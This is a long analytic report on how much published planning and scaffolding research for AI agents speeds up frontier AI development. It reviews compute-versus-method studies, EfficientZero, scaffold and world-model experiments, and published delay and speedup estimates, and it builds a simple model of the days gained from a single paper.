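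The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The other change whose benefit depended on scale was the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding by DeepMind that developers should enlarge a model and its training data in equal proportion. By 2023 it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

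All the other changes in this reconstruction together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the factors gives a total of about 3,360 before rounding. To divide the credit, the researchers took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88%.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and frontier models of 2023 had many billions. When the researchers varied the assumed difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

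According to Barnett, the Google team that invented the transformer ran its experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Hundreds of universities could have afforded that machine, but Google made the discovery, so ideas that can be found on a small budget don't necessarily come from outside researchers. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much computation, which very few universities could have paid for.

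The transformer is built around attention, a mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced at universities in 2014. Barnett's list omits outside contributions like this because it credits each innovation to the paper that introduced it and ignores the work it built on.

Gains that grow with scale are also hard to recognise on a small budget. A university team that compared the two designs on its own machine might have measured an eightfold advantage and seen no sign that it would grow to several hundredfold at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. An outside group would probably abandon such a method. If the group published it anyway, a frontier developer would be the first to learn how well it worked in large models.

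### How much of the frontier is compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked why some models score higher than others. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute, progress that all developers shared, each company's own techniques and the peculiarities of each model.

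At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. GPT-4.5, the best model in the data at the end of the period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best at the start. Shared progress contributed a factor of only 7.5 over the same period. Methods mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold.

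This supports the sceptics, especially given how much frontier developers spend on computing. But it doesn't mean methods contributed only the remaining 10–20%. Nearly all 809 models were already transformers, so the study could not measure the gain from switching to transformers, which was the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. It also can't separate compute from the methods that make large amounts of compute usable. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations spread training across many chips, and developers could not have used 5,000 times as much compute without such methods. The study nevertheless attributes the whole gain to compute.

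The compute figures for some closed models are also outsiders' estimates, although the results were similar without them. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added them back, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. That matters here because reasoning models do much of their planning while they answer.

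### A university planning method that beat DeepMind's

None of these three studies measures planning. Barnett looked only at pretraining, as did Gundlach and colleagues, and Mertens and colleagues looked at exam scores. EfficientZero is a closer case. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute described it in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

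They started from MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a world model and searches with it. MuZero converts the game screen into a list of numbers called a state. For any action, its world model predicts the next state and the points the action will earn. Before each move, MuZero simulates many sequences of actions, concentrating on those that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It then trains to favor the actions it explored most often, so over time it makes better choices even before it searches.

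MuZero needs a lot of play to learn this way, because points and similar signals carry little information about how a game works. Ye and colleagues added a second check that compared the predicted state after each move with the state computed from the real next screen. This gave the world model hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of one.

EfficientZero also predicts the total points over the next several moves instead of the points from each one. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say exactly when. Finally, old recordings of play can mislead a system that has since improved, so EfficientZero uses only the first few moves of an old recording and estimates the rest with a new search.

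The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. A score of 0 means it played no better than random, and 1 means it played as well as a person who had also practised for two hours.

| System | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero (as rebuilt by Ye and colleagues) | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR, the best earlier system | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero without the state check | 0.881 | 0.340 |
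| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |

EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. A few very high scores raise its mean and make it look more dominant than it was. In Breakout, it scored about 14 times the human level, and that game alone accounts for more than a quarter of the mean.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with Christiano about EfficientZero in November 2021. Christiano believed that when an advance would be worth a lot of money, many people are usually working on it already, so progress tends to be steady. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero contradicted this, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero and a small team seemed to have far surpassed it.

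Yudkowsky and Christiano first had to settle how large the improvement was. Yudkowsky asked how much more play the older system would need to catch up, and one outside estimate was about four times as much. Christiano thought it was probably higher. Even so, he guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold improvement would not be shocking.

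He also thought MuZero was the wrong comparison, because DeepMind had not designed it to learn from two hours of play. The best earlier system, SPR, came from a small academic group and already learned by predicting states. He considered it an obvious step to combine SPR's predictions with MuZero's search. Few people had tried it because the search was hard to implement and the benchmark had almost no commercial value.

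Other participants also found the central idea obvious. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, recalled people discussing it in about 2018 and wondered why DeepMind had not already tried it. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, speculated that the idea might have made the system worse at board games, when the company wanted one algorithm for everything.

If they were right, EfficientZero shows that an outside group can beat a frontier developer with an idea the developer could easily have used. It is weaker evidence that outside groups can do this where developers are trying hard. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive step towards very capable AI might come from an equally neglected area. Christiano expected it to come from a crowded field, and said he would be surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

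*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, 2024) extended EfficientZero to a wider range of control tasks and beat DreamerV3, another leading method that learns a world model, on 50 of 66 tasks. But reasoning models came from reinforcement learning on text, and DeepSeek couldn't make a similar tree search work at scale. Christiano's view therefore seems better supported so far for language-model agents, unless a developer is secretly using something like EfficientZero. Planning for these agents is now as crowded and profitable as the fields where he expected outsiders to be least likely to produce a surprise.

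### Scaffolds on current models

Researchers can also test whether adding published planning methods to current models helps. For bug fixing, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less than it used to. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), six scaffolds scored between 33.6% and 53.6%. With the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, three scaffolds scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

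Part of the narrowing may come from the comparison itself, which covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two versions of Opus. But a better model clearly helps, since the scaffold that scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.2% with Opus 4. The survey also found that complicated scaffolds did no better than simple ones with well-chosen tools.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered his predictions in advance and tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three scaffolds. The simplest had the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed the results, all played by the same model. The third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

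On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple scaffold and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only six points. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Among three Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions it did not shrink, and the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. (The Claude figures leave out attempts affected by a software fault.)

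However, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off to save money. That removed the main way these models have learned to plan, so the scaffolds may have been replacing an ability the models normally have. The simple scaffold also had different tools, which could account for part of the 28 points. Starace most expected planning to help on questions with attached documents, but writing a plan first gave an extra advantage there in only one of ten comparisons, and that advantage disappeared once he removed the faulty attempts.

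Tests with reasoning switched on are more relevant to frontier developers. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol at high reasoning settings on mazes, command-line tasks and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. He added one instruction encouraging the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. When it stopped, a script reminded it of its goal and let it continue.

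Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. The instruction also helped in seven of eight maze comparisons but made little consistent difference on the command-line tasks. A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 did better, although it contained no extra information about the games. Rodionov found that 34–60% of its remaining advantage came from one small change, which was to have the script, rather than the model, restart a level after the agent lost. The general agent already had instructions for when to restart but did not use them well.

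These gains are real, but they require more computing, and some may come from longer thinking rather than better organisation. The procedures behind them are also simple, and a frontier developer's engineers could write them once they noticed the problem. An outside group that points out the problem may save them some time, but probably not years.

### World models on current models

The evidence for adding a separate world model is weaker. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator they could consult before acting. The tasks included pushing boxes onto targets and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. On these tasks the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate.

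Most models still did worse on average when the simulator was available, although the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and the larger GPT models used it less than the smaller ones. When agents used it, they often sent it unhelpful queries or misread the results. A more accurate world model would not have solved this, so an outside group could publish an excellent one and see little benefit until somebody trained an agent to use it. ANTE trained forecasting and acting together, but forecasting accounted for a small part of its improvement.

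Learned world models also make mistakes, which can lead an agent to choose a worse action. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), agents that used two earlier methods often did worse than agents with no world model. The paper's new method, WorldEvolver, updates its predictions from experience and did better than the earlier methods in all eight settings. But the improvement over using no world model could be small. In one setting with household tasks, an agent succeeded 26.1% of the time without a world model, 24.6% with WorldEvolver's predictions, and 27.6% when it used those predictions selectively.

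An agent's prediction errors accumulate as it looks further ahead. If each predicted step has a 90% chance of being right, there is only a 59% chance that all five steps of a five-step prediction are right. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes agents that predict the result of each possible click on a website and choose the click with the best predicted result. One of these agents performed about as well as tree search while using far fewer resources, but another got worse as it looked further ahead, according to its developers.

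A coding agent can avoid some of these errors by writing its world model as a program and testing it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that does this in Python. It replays its past moves in the program to check that the results match what happened in the game, simplifies the code and then plans with it. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tests which parts matter. The simplest version describes the game in ordinary language, and the others add the program, then the simplification, then the checking.

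With GPT-5.5, the written description worked better than a program without checks. The complete version scored highest in every condition of the main study, sometimes narrowly, but used far more computing. A stronger model or a higher reasoning setting often mattered more than the choice of version.

With the complete version, GPT-5.6-sol finished every level of the 25 public games at both reasoning settings Rodionov tried. At the higher setting, it also finished every level with only the written description, using 41% fewer actions than people. The games came out before the model, so they may have been in its training data. If they weren't, developers could get most of the benefit of the elaborate world model by letting GPT-5.6-sol reason for longer.

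### How long a scaffold's advantage lasts

A scaffold that improves today's model may be unnecessary for the next one, in which case it affects frontier development for only a few months. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, proposes that each combination of model and task needs some minimum amount of scaffolding, and that most commercial scaffolds already exceed it for bug fixing. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

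AI systems can also write scaffolds. *Harness Engineering* describes a system that started with an agent whose only tool was the command line, then automatically revised the scaffold using records of the agent's work. The resulting agent solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. When the system's developers tested the parts separately, long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and better tools raised it by 3.3, while the new instructions lowered it by 2.3. Scaffolds may therefore be among the easiest outside methods for a developer to replace.

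Some scaffolds may be harder to do without. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* includes experiments on small models trained from scratch on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on sequences of nested brackets. A model that can perform every step of a search may be unable to perform the whole search on its own, because that can require a larger model or more steps of reasoning. In that case, training the model on a scaffold's recorded runs would not remove the need for the scaffold.

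As models improve, a scaffold stops helping with tasks they can plan alone, but it may still help with tasks slightly beyond them. This would explain why scaffolds now add little on familiar bug-fixing tasks but still help on unfamiliar games. If so, published planning methods would keep helping at the frontier, though few would stay useful for long.

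## Published estimates and how they were reached

If a planning method helps frontier developers for even a few months, capable AI should arrive some number of days earlier. Nobody has measured that number for outside planning research, either for the whole field or for a single paper. Published estimates cover only related things, such as one researcher's years at OpenAI or a delayed training run at Anthropic. Most of these estimates include a guess, and the size of the result depends heavily on which step of the calculation is guessed.

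### A few tenths of a percent

Christiano worked on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In a footnote added long after he published his defence of that work, he estimated that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called both figures wild guesses.

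The published figures are consistent with each other. The four years from 2017 to 2020 had 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is 4.4 days. Using 0.2% gives 2.9 days, and using 0.5% gives 7.3 days.

The percentage is the least well-supported part of the estimate. Christiano placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. If 100 people had each added 0.3%, together they would account for 30% of all progress, which is believable for a field that was still fairly small. But the ranking and the percentage both come from Christiano's intuition, so the ranking doesn't confirm the percentage.

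A critic objected that making AI more capable is much easier than making it safe, so even a little work on capabilities would have a large effect. Christiano replied that the number of days depends on his contribution relative to everyone else's, and that his share stays the same if progress is easy because it is easy for other researchers too.

Christiano's guess covers his part in training language models as well as human feedback. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they helped to train language models at all. His estimate for human feedback alone would presumably be lower.

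Turning a percentage of past progress into days also requires an assumption about the future. Suppose that by the end of 2020 Christiano's work had put the field 4.4 days ahead, measured at the pace of those years. If AI later advances twice as fast, the same progress would take 2.2 days, so powerful AI would arrive only that much earlier. Christiano elsewhere guessed that half a day is lost later for each day gained, which would reduce the figure again. His estimate of "a few days" is vague enough that he may already have allowed for some of this.

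Christiano wrote that a few days is in some sense a big acceleration for one person to cause, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it. He still thought the harm was small, because in 2018 very few people were doing anything to reduce the risks from AI, so each week of acceleration meant losing little safety work.

A typical outside researcher should expect a smaller effect than Christiano's. He worked inside a frontier developer, alongside the engineers who trained its models, when few people worked on the problem. A university researcher who publishes a planning method in 2026 has none of those advantages. The figure is not an upper bound on the combined effect of thousands of outside researchers.

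### Ten billion dollars of investment

In the comments on the same post, Habryka gave a much larger estimate. He thought ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because he thought Habryka was talking about a much smaller pool of money.

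To reach his estimate, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He guessed that this total could differ by about 50% depending on market conditions and on which products succeeded, and that products accounted for half of the difference, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed modest to him for the most successful AI product to date.

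Another commenter thought the total was inflated. If four large technology companies each spent $50 billion, at $300,000 per employee plus twice that on equipment, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. These companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for all the major companies together. Keeping Habryka's separate guess of $100 billion for startups would lower the total to $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7%.

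Christiano also objected that, with credit on this scale, the causes of the AI boom would add up to far more than the boom itself, but he later conceded that the mathematics allows more such causes than he had implied. Suppose 100 independent events could each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Their effects partly cancel, so the typical swing in the total is $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. (Variances add, and 100 × 10² = 100².) A $100 billion swing could therefore have many causes of the size Habryka had in mind, though not an unlimited number.

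Once they agreed on the total, Christiano accepted that $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring very capable AI forward by one to two weeks, and a single-year increase by less than a week. He gave no calculation, but said the answer depended on how fast investment was already growing, how quickly extra money loses its effect and how much skilled people matter.

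A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If investment doubles every year, a lasting 2% increase puts it about 10 days ahead of schedule, and a 5% increase puts it about 26 days ahead. Money is only one input to progress, so a speed-up of one to two weeks is reasonable. If the increase lasts only one year and progress rises with the square root of spending, an extra 2–5% adds between four and nine days of progress.

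Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT sped up AI development by one to four weeks overall. He said he hadn't thought about it much, and he suspected that the number of people it drew into the field mattered more than the effect on timing.

Habryka arrived at 8 to 16 weeks. Most of the difference arises because he counted investment attributed to ChatGPT as three to five times as effective at speeding up general AI as average AI investment. He reasoned that this money was more likely to go to companies that pursue general AI, whereas much AI spending goes to applications such as driver assistance or product recommendations. He had long guessed, "randomly" in his own word, that a dollar spent on an application speeds up general AI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on pursuing it directly.

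Such a multiplier could arise if a fifth of ordinary AI spending goes toward general AI, the rest goes to applications, and an application dollar has a tenth of the effect of a dollar directed at general AI. The average dollar then has 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the effect of a directed dollar. If all of ChatGPT's money was directed at general AI, each dollar did about 3.6 times as much as the average. The result is very sensitive to the guess about applications. If an application dollar has half the effect of a directed one, the multiplier falls to about 1.7.

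Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added some time for the small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He credited human feedback with at least half of the effect, so his figure for that method would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought the method had made only a modest difference to ChatGPT, so he would presumably credit it with a small part of his own lower estimate.

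Even if human feedback brought ChatGPT's release forward, powerful AI would not arrive earlier by the same amount, since most other research continued at nearly its old pace. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT, the public would probably have noticed how good language models had become when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks later. He estimated that the earlier attention brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, which implies half a day to two days for each week of earlier attention.

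Christiano suggested estimating how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long, instead of treating the money as new. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year but GPT-4 would have caused the same increase 15 weeks later, ChatGPT's release added only about $2.9 billion.

Habryka's larger worry, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture, was that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the developers already leading it and would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter expected them to make regulation easier, because large companies often favour rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

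Christiano put the effect of the release at four weeks at most, and Habryka put it at eight weeks at least, a smaller gap than their tone suggested. They disagreed far more about how much credit human feedback deserved, and that disagreement is the one that matters for estimating the effect of a published method.

### A six-week delay in training

The most detailed published calculation concerns a frontier developer that slowed down. On November 30, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had disclosed a training delay in an essay about pacing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve the model's alignment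 and the security of its weights. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimated the effect the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median estimate of 2–3 days for the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. That is 5–7% of the six weeks, but six weeks can still be enough for Anthropic to lose its competitive position.

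*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation of AI research in which AI gradually takes over the work. The simulation's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. A developer can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips, or by finding methods that need half as many.

In the simulation, research raises software efficiency. Research has three main inputs: coding labour, from people and AI, which turns ideas into experiments; computing power to run those experiments; and research taste, the skill of choosing good directions and learning from the results. More effective compute makes the AI better at coding and gives it better taste, so research goes faster and raises effective compute again. But new ideas become harder to find, and faster coding helps less and less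 once experiments have to wait for chips.

The forecasters then need to estimate how much effective compute would automate all of a company's coding. They originally extended the trend in METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete, and guessed what task length would correspond to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any does, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards.

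The forecasters now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend until the speed matches full automation. In this example, programmers would work 2 times as fast after one doubling, 3 times after two and 5 times after three. Later milestones include an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

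The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of dates and a median. They can estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the dates with and without it.

This structure helps explain why a six-week delay could have so little effect. In most of the simulations, more than half of the progress comes from better software, and Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models could keep running experiments in November and December, and the training run that starts in January can use their findings.

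The group and others have used the same approach to study policies that slow the research itself, which move the date more. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model to estimate how long such a rule would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that developers may spend on making AI more capable.

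| Change | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
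| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research two weeks late, so the next model is a little worse or later than it would have been, and the losses accumulate. The losses are limited because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind.

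The cap has the largest effect because it reduces the number of experiments a company can run. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut the computing power for that research by about three-quarters. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with waiting periods, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting periods bring longer-term benefits.

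An outside planning method could resemble either the single delay or the waiting period. If a developer uses the method only to make a product more reliable, losing it for six months would barely affect the research that produces the next model. If the developer's own research agents use it to plan experiments, losing it would make every later model slightly worse or later, as a waiting period does. Two methods with the same lead time and benchmark score could have very different effects. This difference mattered less when Christiano was working on human feedback, because AI then did almost none of the research.

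When the group rebuilt the model in 2025, its forecast for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence. Data support only some of the values in the model, and the rest are intuitive guesses. For one input, how much faster research would go if coding labour were unlimited, the forecasters' 90% range ran from 2 times to 201 times.

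In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all expect AI to become able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

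A single assumption can make a similar difference. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the model so that one part of research taste, judging whether a measured improvement is real, improves slowly because it is hard to train. This moved the projected arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

An estimate of 2–3 days can be meaningful even though the model's dates can move by 20 months, because the estimate is the difference between two dates and many errors affect both equally. If expert-level AI will arrive in 2029 instead of 2027 with or without Anthropic's delay, the two dates could still be a few days apart.

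Errors in the assumptions about the research process don't cancel in this way. If larger pretrained models contribute more to research than the simulation assumes, and software improvements contribute less, a late training run would set progress back by more than 2–3 days. The division of progress between continuing research and the delayed run is therefore the weakest step in this estimate. Also, if a competitor is slightly ahead of Anthropic, a delay at Anthropic alone might not change when the first dangerous AI arrives.

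### A survey about whether to speed agents up

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better measurements of what language models and the agents built from them could do. She expected this to make superhuman AI arrive sooner, since good tests help developers improve their designs and impressive results attract investors. She thought the benefits were larger, because the measurements could convince people that powerful AI was coming soon and could show when developers needed to take stronger precautions.

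Before going ahead with the funding, Cotra sent a survey to 47 senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. She wanted to avoid acting alone on something most informed people opposed. Thirty replied. Eleven were positive about the funding, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour.

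Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated their own views as largely independent. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and although she tried to include different schools of thought, all the respondents worked on AI risk.

Respondents did not have to estimate, in days, how much the funding would speed up frontier labs. "Positive" and "lean positive" differed in confidence, so people who expected a speedup of an hour and people who expected a month could give the same answer. The question also combined the speedup with every other effect of the funding. Nate Soares, who had no idea whether the funding was good, worried mainly that tests would give people a false sense of security, a concern unrelated to the speedup.

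The survey was also about measuring agents, whereas publishing a planning method directly improves them. Habryka's reply comes closest to addressing that case. He leaned positive, but said it depended on how much research on frontier agents the money would encourage. He thought it would probably be good to fund fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million, and bad to fund a $5 million run that trained frontier language models on many different games.

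## Calculating a speedup for one planning method

Estimating the speedup from a single planning paper requires multiplying several guesses together, as the simple model below does. All its values are illustrative, and it is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter.

Net days gained = *a* × *L* × *g* × (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the chance that frontier developers adopt the method and it works at their scale, *L* is the lead time in days, *c* is the repayment, and *g* is the fraction by which the method raises the rate of AI progress. If *g* is 2%, developers who have the method make 102 days' worth of ordinary progress in 100 days.

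Suppose a university group publishes a search method in January, a developer would otherwise have found it 180 days later, and *g* is 2%. By July, the field is 3.6 days ahead of where it would have been. From then on, both timelines have the method and move at the same speed. If half the lead later disappears, 1.8 days remain. If the chance that developers would adopt the method was only 30%, the expected gain is 0.54 days, or about 13 hours.

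| Case | *a* | *L* | *g* | *c* | Net days gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.0015 (about 2 minutes) |
| Middle | 0.3 | 180 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.54 (about 13 hours) |
| High | 0.8 | 540 | 10% | 0 | 43 |

The high result is 28,800 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 20. Each extreme requires four unusual values at once. If each input had an independent one-in-ten chance of being as favourable as in the high case, only one method in 10,000 would reach the high result. The speedup from one paper in the high case would also be about ten times the few days that Christiano guessed for his four years at OpenAI.

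### Which guess matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Days at the low-case value | Days at the high-case value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption (*a*) | 0.18 | 1.44 | 8 |
| Lead time (*L*) | 0.09 | 1.62 | 18 |
| Rise in the rate of progress (*g*) | 0.135 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Repayment (*c*) | 0.108 | 1.08 | 10 |

The result depends most on *g*, the rise in the rate of progress, and almost as much on lead time. This ranking depends on the range assumed for each input. If everyone agreed that *g* was between 1% and 4%, it would matter least, but they don't. There is some evidence about lead times, from protein databanks and the dates of papers, but *g* is close to pure guesswork.

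Repayment could also be negative. Christiano expected this in fields that already attract heavy investment, as planning for agents now does. A repayment of −0.5 raises the middle case to 1.62 days.

Multiplying average values gives the right average only if the inputs are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers will readily adopt an obviously good method, but someone else would soon have found it too. Suppose half of all methods are obvious, with a 50% chance of adoption and a lead of 30 days, and half are strange, with a 10% chance and a lead of 330 days. The averages are still 30% and 180 days, as in the middle case, but the expected gain falls from 0.54 days to 0.24.

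Other links between inputs push the estimate up. If the methods that nobody else would have found for years are also the ones that speed up research most, long leads and high values of *g* occur together. Pairing a 30-day lead with a *g* of 0.5%, and a 330-day lead with a *g* of 3.5%, again keeps the averages at the middle case but raises the expected gain to 0.88 days. Nobody has good data on either pattern, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

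### When one paper in a hundred does nearly all the work

The middle result of 0.54 days is an average of two possible outcomes, a 70% chance of no gain and a 30% chance of gaining 1.8 days. The gains from planning research as a whole may be much more lopsided. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One of them thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which a few experiments account for much of the total value.

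Suppose a planning paper has a 99% chance of bringing capable AI forward by 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes, and a 1% chance of bringing it forward by 30 days. The average speedup is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 30 ≈ 0.31 days. About 97% of that comes from the 1% chance of 30 days, and a typical paper has about a thirtieth of the average effect.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a small probability that is very hard to check. If the chance of a large success is 0.1% instead of 1%, the average falls to 0.04 days, and if it is 3%, the average rises to 0.91 days. Studying past papers may not settle the question. If the true chance is 1%, someone who examined 100 papers of this kind would have a 37% chance of finding no large success, and would then estimate the average at 0.01 days, which is 31 times too low.

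A 30-day success would require the method to make all AI progress 5.6% faster for 540 days, even if developers were certain to adopt it, would otherwise have waited that long for it, and lost none of the gain later. A method that only improves one kind of agent is unlikely to do this.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually start with a method's compute-equivalent gain, because they can calculate it from test scores. The gain is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates it for a range of methods that developers add after a model's main training. On school maths problems, for example, chain-of-thought prompting helped a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM more than moving to the largest version did. The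 largest version took about nine times as much compute to train, so the gain was about 9.

Most of the surveyed methods had gains above 5 on some benchmark, and several had gains above 20. LATS was the closest to planning research. It is an agent that explores a tree of possible actions, tests the code it writes and reflects on its failures. With GPT-3.5, it beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems. Outsiders thought GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain would be above 10. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute for each answer. There was too little data to estimate a gain for Tree of Thoughts, the best-known of the 2023 tree searches.

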